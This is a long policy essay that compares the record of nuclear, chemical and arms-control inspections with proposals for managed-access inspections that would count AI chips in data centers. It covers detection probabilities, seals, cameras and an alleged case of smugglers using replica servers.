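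In September Iran called normal inspections "materially impracticable" while it was under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran can make this argument whether or not anyone leaked. It had let inspectors into sites that were bombed anyway, so it now sees little benefit in letting them back. Murphy reports that in the quarter before the board's November meeting, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

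### The American and Soviet record

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about spying long before they inspected each other. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the difficulty, Daley explains, was that instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspection visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and they also disagreed about procedures. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which both countries continued for more than 25 years.

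No inspections took place, so the episode shows only how much harm the fear of spying could do. Four more visits would probably have made little difference to Soviet security, because what visitors can learn depends less on the number of visits than on their route, equipment and escorts.

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, allowed far more visits. The missiles' mobile launchers could evade satellites, so the treaty was hard to verify without inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA still recommended doing without them at one point, and experts who usually supported arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". The Soviet Union feared that Americans would discover the weaknesses of weapons the treaty did not cover.

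The negotiators settled on visits to listed sites. Each side could make up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years (20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five), in addition to visits to confirm the initial inventories and watch missiles being destroyed. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors could live beside one at Magna, Utah. At Votkinsk, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles.

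The START treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, extended inspections to long-range nuclear forces. Each year, each side could make up to 15 visits to check declared numbers and up to 10 to count the warheads on missiles, in addition to other types of visits.

The United States and the Soviet Union each had to assume that the other's teams included intelligence officers, and prepared accordingly. In 1988 the United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to send out American inspectors and escort Soviet ones. The Defense Department later started a program to help bases and contractors work out what visitors could learn from a site and hide what inspectors didn't need to see. These preparations cost money and disrupted work, but because of them Soviet inspectors seldom saw anything their hosts had not considered first.

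No loss of secrets comparable to the UNSCOM affair is publicly known under either treaty. Moscow did obtain very damaging secrets during those years, but from American insiders. Aldrich Ames of the CIA began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI had started earlier. Inspectors under escort at a missile base could hardly have learned as much as these two men gave away.

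### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

| | UNSCOM in Iraq | IAEA in Iran | INF and START |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who employed the inspectors?** | Mostly national governments, under a UN flag | The IAEA | The rival government |
| **Did each side inspect the other?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Was a foreign power trying to overthrow or bomb the host?** | Yes | Yes, by June 2025 | No |
| **Known misuse of access** | Confirmed eavesdropping, probable use in targeting | Alleged, not proved | None on a similar scale |

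Who employs inspectors matters less than the UN's reforms suggest. American and Soviet inspectors worked for the rival of the country they were inspecting, and their inspections went well. UNSCOM's arrangement was dangerous because its inspectors had the access of neutral officials while some of them served one government. A host that knows it is admitting a rival's officers can escort them accordingly. But Iraq had lost a war, and would have had trouble imposing such limits even if it had known who every inspector worked for.

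Reciprocity probably helped the superpowers more. If the United States had hidden antennas in its equipment at Votkinsk, it would have had to expect the Soviet Union to do something similar in Utah, and it could have lost its own access if the Soviets found them. Iraq could only threaten to expel the inspectors, and when it expelled them, it confirmed American suspicions.

The rival's intentions may matter most. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him, so information about his guards was immediately useful. Washington and Moscow spied on each other constantly, but neither could use a map of a missile base to attack without risking nuclear retaliation. But these conditions occurred together, and three cases are too few to show which one was decisive.

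An agreement between the United States and China to inspect each other's AI clusters would resemble the INF Treaty in all these respects. An agreement under which great powers inspected a smaller country's data centers, without admitting inspectors themselves, would be more like the inspections in Iraq. Even the comparison with the INF Treaty is less reassuring about theft than about bombing, because theft can happen in peacetime.

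The good record of INF and START may also be partly an illusion, because successful spying tends to stay secret. The UNSCOM operations became public because UN officials, American officials and a former inspector were quarreling, and American newspapers printed what they said. The Soviet Union had no comparable press. If each secret operation had a 20% chance of becoming public, three operations would all stay hidden about 51% of the time. Defectors and opened archives have since exposed many other Soviet operations but none by the inspectors, which is some evidence that the inspectors took little, though a host would be unwise to rely on it.

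## How does managed access protect secrets in chemical and nuclear inspections?

A host can't be sure that inspectors will keep quiet about what they see, so it is safer to control what they see. Under managed access, the host may cover a machine, clear a desk or let only one inspector into a room. Unlike a host that simply refuses access, it must then answer the question about compliance in some other way.

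### The rules for chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has unusually detailed rules on managed access. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that its members have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, which may take place at any facility, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. So inspectors could arrive at a missile factory or a drug company's laboratory that has never handled a chemical weapon.

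Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, gives examples of what the host may do to protect itself:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present
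- let inspectors choose only a certain number or percentage of buildings or rooms, which the treaty calls random selective access
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

The limit on sample analysis is especially useful to companies because a full analysis of liquid from a drug plant could reveal a recipe, whereas a limited one shows only whether the liquid contains a listed chemical. Random selective access works best against large violations. If inspectors may enter ten of a building's 40 rooms, chosen at random, they have a 25% chance of finding a violation that occupies one room, but a 92% chance of entering at least one of the rooms of a forbidden production line that occupies eight.

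In return, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, given any constitutional limits on searches. It may take measures to protect national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation. Wherever it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it is hiding is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

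The host also gets time to prepare. For a site it has not declared, the deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival in the country:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the proposed boundary of the site or suggests another |
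| 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours | The host lets the inspectors in, for up to 84 hours |

A host that uses all of this time has at least five days between learning which site the inspectors want to see and letting them in. That is long enough to remove a lot of equipment. But once the inspectors reach the site's boundary, they can monitor the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air, soil and wastewater samples nearby. Making chemical weapons tends to leave traces that five days of cleaning may not remove. Small objects are harder to keep from leaving the site, because inspectors are not allowed to search people on their way out or their private cars.

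The host country has some say over who inspects its site. It can reject people on the OPCW's list of inspectors in advance, but it can't remove anyone from the team once it has received notice of an inspection. Citizens of the host country and of the country that requested the inspection may not join the team, so a rival can't request an inspection and put its own officers on the team. The requesting country can send an observer, who may stay in touch with its embassy, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees.

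Other rules limit what inspectors take away. They may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and they must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential details, but the OPCW makes the final decision.

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex is as binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. It requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If one of them leaks a secret, such as a company's formula, the leaker might be punished, but the OPCW itself is not liable for the company's loss.

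### The shorter nuclear rule

Since 1997, the IAEA has asked countries to accept an Additional Protocol, which lets its inspectors visit more places than they can in ordinary nuclear inspections. Under Article 7 of the model text, a host can ask for managed access to stop the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The preamble to the British protocol (UK government, 2018) also directs the agency to take into account the need to protect industrial secrets.

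Article 7 doesn't list permitted measures, so each host has to work them out with the IAEA. It also doesn't mention national security as a reason to restrict access, though the United States added a national security exclusion to its own protocol. More importantly, Article 7 holds the host to a stricter test, at least on paper. Under the chemical treaty, the host must make every reasonable effort to resolve the doubt, but it could do that and still leave the question open. Under Article 7, the restrictions must not stop the IAEA from doing what it needs to to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The test therefore depends on what the inspectors can establish, not on how hard the host tried.

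### Short-notice visits to centrifuge halls

The IAEA had already faced the same problem in the 1970s at plants that enrich uranium. These plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235. Fuel for power reactors usually contains up to 5% uranium-235 and bombs about 90%, but the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Inspectors therefore need to know what happens in the centrifuge halls. The operators want to keep them out, because a centrifuge's design is a valuable trade secret that could also help another country build a bomb.

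A former IAEA negotiator recalls in PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants* that inspectors were told they could not enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. From outside, he says, they could give no assurance that it was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) says that disagreements over issues such as access had delayed a common approach for more than a decade. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which developed the Almelo technology together, could not agree among themselves either. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors.

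After more than two years of study in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, these three countries reached a compromise in 1983 with the United States, Japan, Australia, the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the terms. At a plant of moderate size, inspectors would come 12 to 15 times a year to examine records and measure uranium outside the centrifuge halls. They would also enter the halls 4 to 12 times a year, sometimes without warning, and the operator had to let them in within two hours.

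In two hours, an operator can put away drawings and cover an open machine, but probably can't rearrange the pipes in a hall and remove every trace of bomb-grade uranium. Inspectors could therefore check whether a hall was making highly enriched uranium without learning how a centrifuge worked inside. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that the project concluded this approach met the agency's goals and minimized the risk of revealing secrets. Another aim of the project was to apply the same rules to every country with the technology, so that no operator would have to show its competitors' governments more than they showed in return.

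The compromise left a serious gap, because an operator could secretly bring in extra uranium, enrich it to an ordinary 5% and take it away again. Inspectors in the halls would see nothing unusual, and the accounts would balance because the extra uranium had never been in them. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) calculates that reaching 5% takes more than three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, so a fairly small hidden plant could enrich the uranium the rest of the way.

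Boyer, Gordon and Jo proposed a way to close this gap without giving inspectors a better view of the centrifuges. Operators would use a tamper-resistant computer, called a mailbox, to record which uranium cylinders they had connected. Inspectors would arrive on random days and compare the entries with the cylinders, while cameras watched for anyone removing a cylinder before the inspectors arrived.

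In their example, a plant has 20% more capacity than its operator admits. Using the extra capacity, the operator needs 19 days to make what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, which for low-enriched uranium means 75 kilograms of uranium-235. If inspectors make *r* random visits during the 351 days when the operator might cheat, the chance that at least one visit catches the extra cylinders is

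1 − (1 − 19/351)<sup>r</sup>

Thirteen visits raise the chance to just above 50%, which is the IAEA's goal for this kind of uranium. The agency had begun introducing mailboxes and random inspections by 2010, after a successful trial at a plant in Gronau, Germany.

### What Brazil hid at Resende

In 2004 Brazil put a screen around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It said the machines were a novel technology that it had to protect from competitors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* explains that the centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that Brazil reportedly thought two hours' notice of an inspection would not give it enough time to cover the sensitive parts.

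In April, inspectors could only look around the outside of the plant and monitor the uranium entering and leaving it. In October, Brazil let them see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. The Arms Control Association reported that, according to Brazil's nuclear chief, the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access".

Under a compromise late that year, Brazil could hide the bearings in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts, presumably so the casings would hide the bearings without a screen. The IAEA planned extra surveillance where uranium enters and leaves the centrifuges, and Squassoni and Fite write that its officials were reportedly confident in the arrangement. Inspectors could therefore account for the declared uranium and check the visible pipework, but could not find out how the centrifuges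 worked or who had designed them.

*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, a 2004 article in Science, warned that Brazil could connect screened centrifuges to a hidden uranium supply. Inspectors would see only part of the enriched uranium the plant was making and conclude that the plant was inefficient. The article predates the October visit, and its warning applies best to a complete screen. Inspectors who can see the pipes and valves are much more likely to notice an extra connection.

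Seeing the pipes doesn't tell inspectors how much the plant could produce, however. Brazil claimed that its equipment was up to 30% more efficient than earlier designs, according to the Arms Control Association, and it wanted to keep this advantage from competitors. But inspectors who don't know a plant's true efficiency can't tell how much spare capacity it has for cheating. Managed access is much harder in a case like this, where judging compliance partly depends on knowing the commercial secret.

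Resende's small size limited the danger. According to the Science article, by 2014 it would have about a fifth of the capacity of Boyer, Gordon and Jo's example plant. By the same arithmetic, an operator who hid 20% of that capacity would need about 92 days to make a significant quantity, and three random visits would have a 60% chance of detecting this.

The article also suggested that Brazil's real motive was to hide where its design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested a German engineer whose former employer developed centrifuges for the European company Urenco, and there was evidence that he had helped the Brazilian program. Brazil said its technology was entirely Brazilian. If the suggestion was right, the panels protected an embarrassing secret that was irrelevant to whether any uranium was missing.

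Inspectors have kept visiting Brazil's nuclear plants. ABACC is the agency that Brazil and Argentina set up to inspect each other. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes joint inspections with the IAEA that year, including unannounced ones, and records 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries.

### How an information barrier works

Inspectors sometimes need to measure the object that the host needs to hide, so covering it with panels doesn't help. To confirm that a country is dismantling a nuclear warhead, inspectors have to know that a sealed container holds one. A detailed radiation reading could help show this, but it could also reveal design secrets. An information barrier takes the reading, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only whether the object passed.

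In 2007, Britain and Norway began developing a device to confirm that declared radioactive material is present without revealing the measurement. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a detector that measures gamma rays and an electronic unit that shows a green light if the material is present and a red light if it is not. The unit then deletes the measurement. Because a host could easily rig the light, the two countries designed the device jointly and built it from ordinary parts. Before using it, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and could then take the old one apart.

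A device like this can still leak secrets if inspectors can change the test. A later version checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, since the exact ratio in a warhead may be secret. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, each answer could halve the range of possible ratios, and ten answers could narrow it about a thousandfold. The two sides therefore have to fix the threshold in advance.

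The device has measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, but *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) calls it a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

### The British and Norwegian exercises

In June 2009 the two countries tested the device and managed access together in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing Torland, a nuclear power that was dismantling a bomb, and Britain playing Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that was inspecting the work. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, so nobody could learn anything about a real weapon.

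Torland searched the inspectors with a metal detector and made them hand over their phones and watches. It covered sensitive objects, marked off forbidden areas, and supplied all the equipment used inside. Its own staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors wrote on numbered notepads, and Torland read their notes before releasing them.

A few inspectors saw the bomb's outer casing, but for most of the process the inspectors saw only closed containers at agreed stages. They sealed the containers and parts of the rooms with glitter set in glue, and later compared photographs to check that nobody had replaced a seal. They also checked other containers for radioactive material before letting them leave. The information barrier showed a green light all four times they used it.

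The inspectors had high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. But none of the measures could confirm that an object was the declared type of bomb, which arms-control specialists call the initialization problem. Perfect seals can show that the item in the store is the one that entered the laboratory, but the host could have started with a fake.

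There were also practical failures. Some seals peeled off painted walls. The inspectors couldn't seal covered tools that the host needed for its work, and these tools could have concealed radioactive material. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Norway and the United Kingdom also suggest that a host agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen them all, because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret.

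An exercise in December 2010 went worse for the inspectors. Britain hosted this one at its real Atomic Weapons Establishment, and its team had instructions to put security first and not to volunteer help. The Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and could not discuss how the container was made. They couldn't work out how someone might divert material or judge whether the seals would work, and they left with an incomplete picture of the facility. The two exercises had different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a host can follow the rules of managed access and still make an inspection nearly useless. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend settling detailed procedures before a visit, so that inspectors don't have to depend on a helpful host.

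The good result in 2009 may also be partly due to the teams becoming friendlier during the week. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors can mistake trust in the people for confidence in the process. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a similar exercise that the United States and the United Kingdom ran in 2010 and 2011. Both countries were nuclear powers but, like Norway and the United Kingdom, they were close allies. None of these exercises shows what a host intent on cheating, or an inspector intent on stealing a design, would do.

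### The inspection that nobody has requested

The chemical treaty's challenge inspections could provide that evidence, but no country had requested one by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). When members have raised concerns, in Syria and elsewhere, the OPCW has sent specially arranged missions instead. It still trains for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practiced complex scenarios with real chemical agents in Slovakia. Many of the 193 members are less prepared, as 51 had not said where inspectors should enter the country and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

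The rules may discourage governments from requesting inspections. A government has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its spies. It would also be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and the accused country could demand an inspection in return. So the lack of requests doesn't prove that managed access would fail, but nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile host with five days to prepare.

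### Why the biological weapons talks failed

A proposed inspection system for biological weapons failed even though it included managed access. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but did not create an inspection body. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations, with managed access to protect companies and military laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would endanger national security and confidential business information without doing much to catch violators. The American drug industry had also opposed intrusive visits.

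The two American complaints are connected. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out without seeing the centrifuges. Weighing doesn't work for bacteria, which can multiply from a tiny sample. Testing only for listed agents is also less conclusive than for chemicals, because legitimate laboratories may keep dangerous organisms to develop vaccines. To learn what a company was doing, inspectors would often have to examine the strains, methods and records it most wants to protect. Many European governments had still been willing to continue with the draft, so the technical difficulty alone doesn't explain the failure.

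### Can a host use managed access to hide a violation?

Critics of managed access point out that a cover meant to protect proprietary equipment can also hide a forbidden machine. The host also knows the site far better than the inspectors do, and under the chemical treaty it decides how much of a cover to lift.

Defenders of managed access can reply that a cheat has to fool several checks. Someone who hides a chemical plant's production line under covers must also keep traces out of the soil and wastewater, and hope that inspectors don't choose a room with evidence in it. The inspectors' report must also describe how much access the host gave and whether it was enough, so other governments will learn if the host was uncooperative.

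Managed access can also make refusing an inspection stronger evidence of a violation. Iraq's refusals were weak evidence of hidden weapons because it had other secrets to protect. A host that can cover such secrets during an inspection has less reason to refuse one.

However, a guilty host can also agree to a visit and use the covers. Suppose an observer thinks the chance of guilt is 50%, an innocent host that can use covers would refuse 10% of the time, and a guilty host would refuse 30% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt to 75%, but an accepted visit lowers it only to about 44%. Because acceptance alone is not very reassuring, the inspectors still need proof that a cheating host could not easily fake. A glance from a doorway might not be enough, but a radiation test using a device that both sides designed and checked would be much harder to fool.

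## How would managed access work in an AI data center?

Managed access works well for counting chips, because a host can hide almost everything else in a data center and still let an inspector count. Suppose a host declares that one site holds 64,000 AI chips, in 1,000 racks of 64 chips each, and that none have left since the last visit. A rival wants an inspector to check both claims.

No rival states are known to have tried managed access in an AI data center. Harack and colleagues point out that states would still have to devise AI equivalents of the covers and measuring rules used in nuclear inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. It was written for American export controls, and would have the Commerce Department or an approved auditor visit to check that chips sold abroad are still where they should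 be. A state can refuse a rival's inspectors, whereas a customer who wants more American chips can't easily refuse such a visit. The hypothetical visit described here therefore follows many of the plan's steps but limits what the inspectors see.

### From the request to the report

| Step | What it proves | What can leak | What the host may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request** | Nothing yet | Which site interests the rival | Particular inspectors, but not the visit |
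| **Advance documents** | What the host claims, in a form it can't change later | Floor plan, chip models, delivery dates | Power, cooling and network diagrams |
| **Briefing and tour** | The halls match the plan | Routes, guards, faces of staff | Phones, interviews, walking without an escort |
| **Choice of racks** | The host did not pick them | Almost nothing | Nothing, or the sample is worthless |
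| **Serial numbers** | The labels match the inventory | Wiring and rack design | Touching equipment, seeing screens |
| **Photographs** | What both sides saw that day | Anything in the background | Cameras that the inspectors bring |
| **Seals** | Nobody has opened the rack since | How often equipment fails | Seals that would delay an urgent repair |
| **Report** | The agreed answer | Whatever the form has room for | Remarks on unrelated matters |

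The agreement could schedule visits at random. A random visit implies no accusation, and the host can't use it to work out what the rival suspects or who its informants are. Visits that depend on an accusation may never happen. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) observes that governments have not demanded challenge inspections when a great power was protecting the violator. It suggests letting unusual computing activity trigger a visit automatically.

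In this example, the host learns one day ahead which site the inspectors will visit, and from then on it films every vehicle that leaves. A day is probably long enough to bring back a few racks from another site, but not hundreds.

The host then sends the documents that Avellar and Grunewald list: an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records, and the escorts' names and credentials. It has to send them before anyone chooses racks, so that it can't adjust the inventory to fit the sample. The map can label each rack with a number instead of a project name. If the serial numbers are sensitive, the host can send a cryptographic hash of the inventory instead and show the inventory itself at the site.

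On arrival, inspectors hand over their phones and are told which areas are closed. Harack and colleagues think inspectors using only their senses would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive in a data center, because they would see only the building's layout, the hardware and its connections. This argument is convincing for model weights and training data, which nobody can read from the outside of a machine, but less convincing for the layout and connections, which are themselves worth hiding.

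In a data center, the host would mostly use covers to hide written information. It can turn off screens, wipe whiteboards, and tape over labels that name a customer or project. It can also hang a curtain in front of a corridor that leads to the power equipment. But it must leave the chips' serial numbers visible or supply them in another way that inspectors can check.

A host employee takes the photographs with the host's camera, framing only the label and the rack number. Avellar and Grunewald want pictures that record the time and location, but a host whose site list is secret might leave out the coordinates. A host that reviews the pictures before releasing them could alter them. Both sides can prevent that by signing a print of each picture before the inspectors leave the hall.

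The inspection report that Avellar and Grunewald propose would list the verified chips, any discrepancies, the host's explanations and recommendations for further action. A rival government needs less detail, perhaps only "racks checked: 60; matched: 59; refused: 1". As in chemical inspections, the report should also record what the host covered. Inspectors can tell their government whatever they remember, so what the host covers and the route inspectors take matter more than the report's wording.

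### How many racks do inspectors need to check?

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 racks differ from the declaration, and that inspectors check 60 racks chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one of the 50 is

1 − (950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941) ≈ 0.958

Each fraction is the chance that the next rack is in order if all the earlier ones were. The inspectors therefore have a little over a 95% chance of catching the host after checking 6% of the racks. At ten minutes per rack, this takes ten hours, while checking every rack would take about a week of work around the clock.

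The number of racks that inspectors need to check hardly grows with the size of the site. If 500 of a site's 10,000 racks differ, checking 60 at random still gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and the inspectors see into only 0.6% of the racks. Sampling therefore protects a large host better than a small one. But the inspectors still have to walk through the halls, and the host has to be ready to show them any rack.

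Sampling works much less well against small violations:

| Racks that differ, out of 1,000 | Chance that 60 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 96% |
| 16 | 63% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 1 | 6% |

Ten racks hold only 640 chips, which may be too few to matter, but a host could collect 6,400 by taking ten racks from each of ten such sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips, in different places, might carry out a large training run together. If inspectors checked 60 racks at each of the ten sites, however, they would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one gap. Four visits to a single site would raise the chance of noticing ten missing racks there from 46% to about 92%, though the inspectors would by then have seen inside about 220 different racks.

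A host that wanted to remove chips undetected would empty whole racks. If it took one chip from every rack, inspectors who read all the serial numbers in any rack would notice. If it took about the same number of chips by emptying 16 racks, it would have a 37% chance of escaping detection. Inspectors could instead draw individual chips from the inventory, as Baker suggests. A sample of 480 chips would almost certainly reveal the 16 empty racks, but inspectors would have to open about 380 racks to find those chips, which would expose more of the site than choosing whole racks.

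The 95% figure also depends on what the host may refuse. If the agreement let the host exclude 50 racks because they do military work, a cheating host would exclude the 50 racks that differ, and the inspectors' chance of finding one would fall to zero. The agreement could instead let the host delay access to a sensitive rack. An inspector would watch the door of the hall while the host finished the job and cleared the machine, and the host would show the rack the next day.

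A random sample of the host's inventory can't reveal chips that aren't listed in it. Baker would have inspectors compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, use equipment to detect chips in areas that supposedly have none, and watch the exits so that nobody moves chips out of a room before the inspectors reach it. These checks require access to far more than the 60 racks. Avellar and Grunewald warn that nuclear inspections in the 1980s concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

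### Fake servers in Southeast Asia

The closest thing to a real test of chip counting took place in warehouses. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice accused three men of conspiring to send servers with restricted AI chips to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, but many of them allegedly went to China.

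When the manufacturer came to audit the servers in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. They had staged thousands in all. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto some of the same replicas. Security cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald identify the manufacturer as Super Micro and add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

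Prosecutors have not proved any of this, and they do not say whether the replicas fooled the inspectors. But if the account is right, a group of smugglers could prepare a convincing display without a state's resources. An inspector who trusted the stickers would not have been helped by checking 60 boxes at random, or even all of them.

A replica is harder to pass off as real in a working data center, because a real rack uses power and gives off heat. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and check the escorts against credentials sent in advance. They treat serial numbers as a quick screen. For stronger proof, a running chip would answer a random challenge using a secret key stored inside it.

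A host employee could type in the challenge from a sheet of paper, which would keep the inspectors' electronics off the host's network. The host would also have to disconnect the rack from the rest of the network, because otherwise a fake chip could relay the challenge to the real one elsewhere. Even then, a capable state might be able to extract the key.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking for particular chips at short notice. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or a similar office. This would work badly between rivals, since an American host would be giving Chinese officials the advanced chips that export controls are meant to keep from them. The host could instead remove a chip chosen by the inspectors during a visit and let them examine it on a bench without taking it away.

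### Showing that no chips have moved

Inspectors can seal the racks they have checked and examine the seals on the next visit to confirm that the chips they counted are still there. But technicians have to break the seals to make repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced chips at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the host in the example would replace about 290 chips a year and would have to open about a quarter of the sealed racks just to replace chips.

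A broken seal would therefore be weak evidence of cheating. The host could strengthen its case by filming each repair and keeping the failed chip until the next visit, when inspectors would check the repaired racks again. Baker also proposes requiring each site to keep newly delivered chips for a minimum period, so that the host can't claim that the chips inspectors ask for arrived recently and have already left.

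If visits are too infrequent, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adding security cameras and controls on everything that leaves the site. The host could operate the cameras and point them at doors instead of screens. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed by the other. They also want each camera to carry a digital certificate, because AI can now generate fake live video.

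Staff could also show inspectors around by video. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, an employee carries the camera and holds up a code to show that the picture is live, while a remote auditor chooses where to go. They rate this as less effective than a visit. Video keeps the rival's staff out of the building, but the rival may be able to record and study every frame.

Princeton University has a similar project on virtual inspections of sensitive nuclear sites, with an international demonstration due in 2028. The New START treaty expired in February 2026, and the project's researchers warn that governments could gradually lose the habit of hosting inspectors as a result. That would also hurt an AI agreement, which would need people who know how to escort a rival's inspectors through a secret building.

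### What the main proposals ask inspectors to do

In 2023, Baker proposed that inspectors confirm the number, location and condition of AI chips across a whole country. Features built into the chips would help verify how they were used. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed broader inspections, including of activity logs, records of large training runs and security measures. They also considered stationing inspectors permanently at some sites. Inspectors could learn more from such visits than from a chip count, but they would also come much closer to seeing the host's training methods.

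*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written later in 2024, combines a chip registry with random checks and cameras. It argues that states could start immediately, because physical access can often stand in for technology that does not exist yet. A host that starts early therefore accepts more exposure than one that waits for better devices.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues proposed a narrower role for inspectors, mainly because millions of AI chips already exist. The inspectors would check all the hardware at a site once. After that, they would return only to examine parts that the host had repaired or the rival had questioned, and to make random checks that nobody can do remotely.

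*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. It also cites a judgment that the strictest audits are not yet feasible. In these, inspectors would arrive at short notice, destroy sample hardware to test it, and watch continuously for deception. Counting chips under managed access is therefore one of the few parts of these plans that two states could try soon.

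### Where the chemical and nuclear comparison fails

At a chemical plant, a cover may hide equipment that an inspector would recognize. In a data center, seeing the uncovered machine would not show what it is computing, so the rival needs other methods, such as monitoring devices, to find out.

A host can also change its workload in seconds. With a day's notice, it could stop a forbidden training run and have the chips answering customers' questions before inspectors arrived. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of the particles that uranium enrichment leaves behind. Racks take much longer to move, so inspections at short notice are good enough for counting chips but not for checking how the host uses them.

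Digital secrets are harder to see than physical ones and easier to steal completely. A visitor who glimpses part of a centrifuge still has to work out how to build one, while a copied set of model weights works as well as the original. A data center host should therefore worry more about what inspectors can plug in than about where they look, which is the concern in a nuclear plant.

The rules would also go out of date sooner than the chemical treaty's. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A new generation of racks might hold more chips or have serial numbers that nobody can read without taking the machine apart. The two sides would need a way to revise the procedures without reopening the whole agreement.

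### Building AI sites apart from everything else

A visit is easier to manage if the site contains only the declared cluster. Harack and colleagues advise governments to start keeping AI data centers away from advanced weapons and the facilities that make or maintain them. If they don't, an otherwise workable inspection plan may be unacceptable, or they may have to move equipment in a hurry when an agreement begins.

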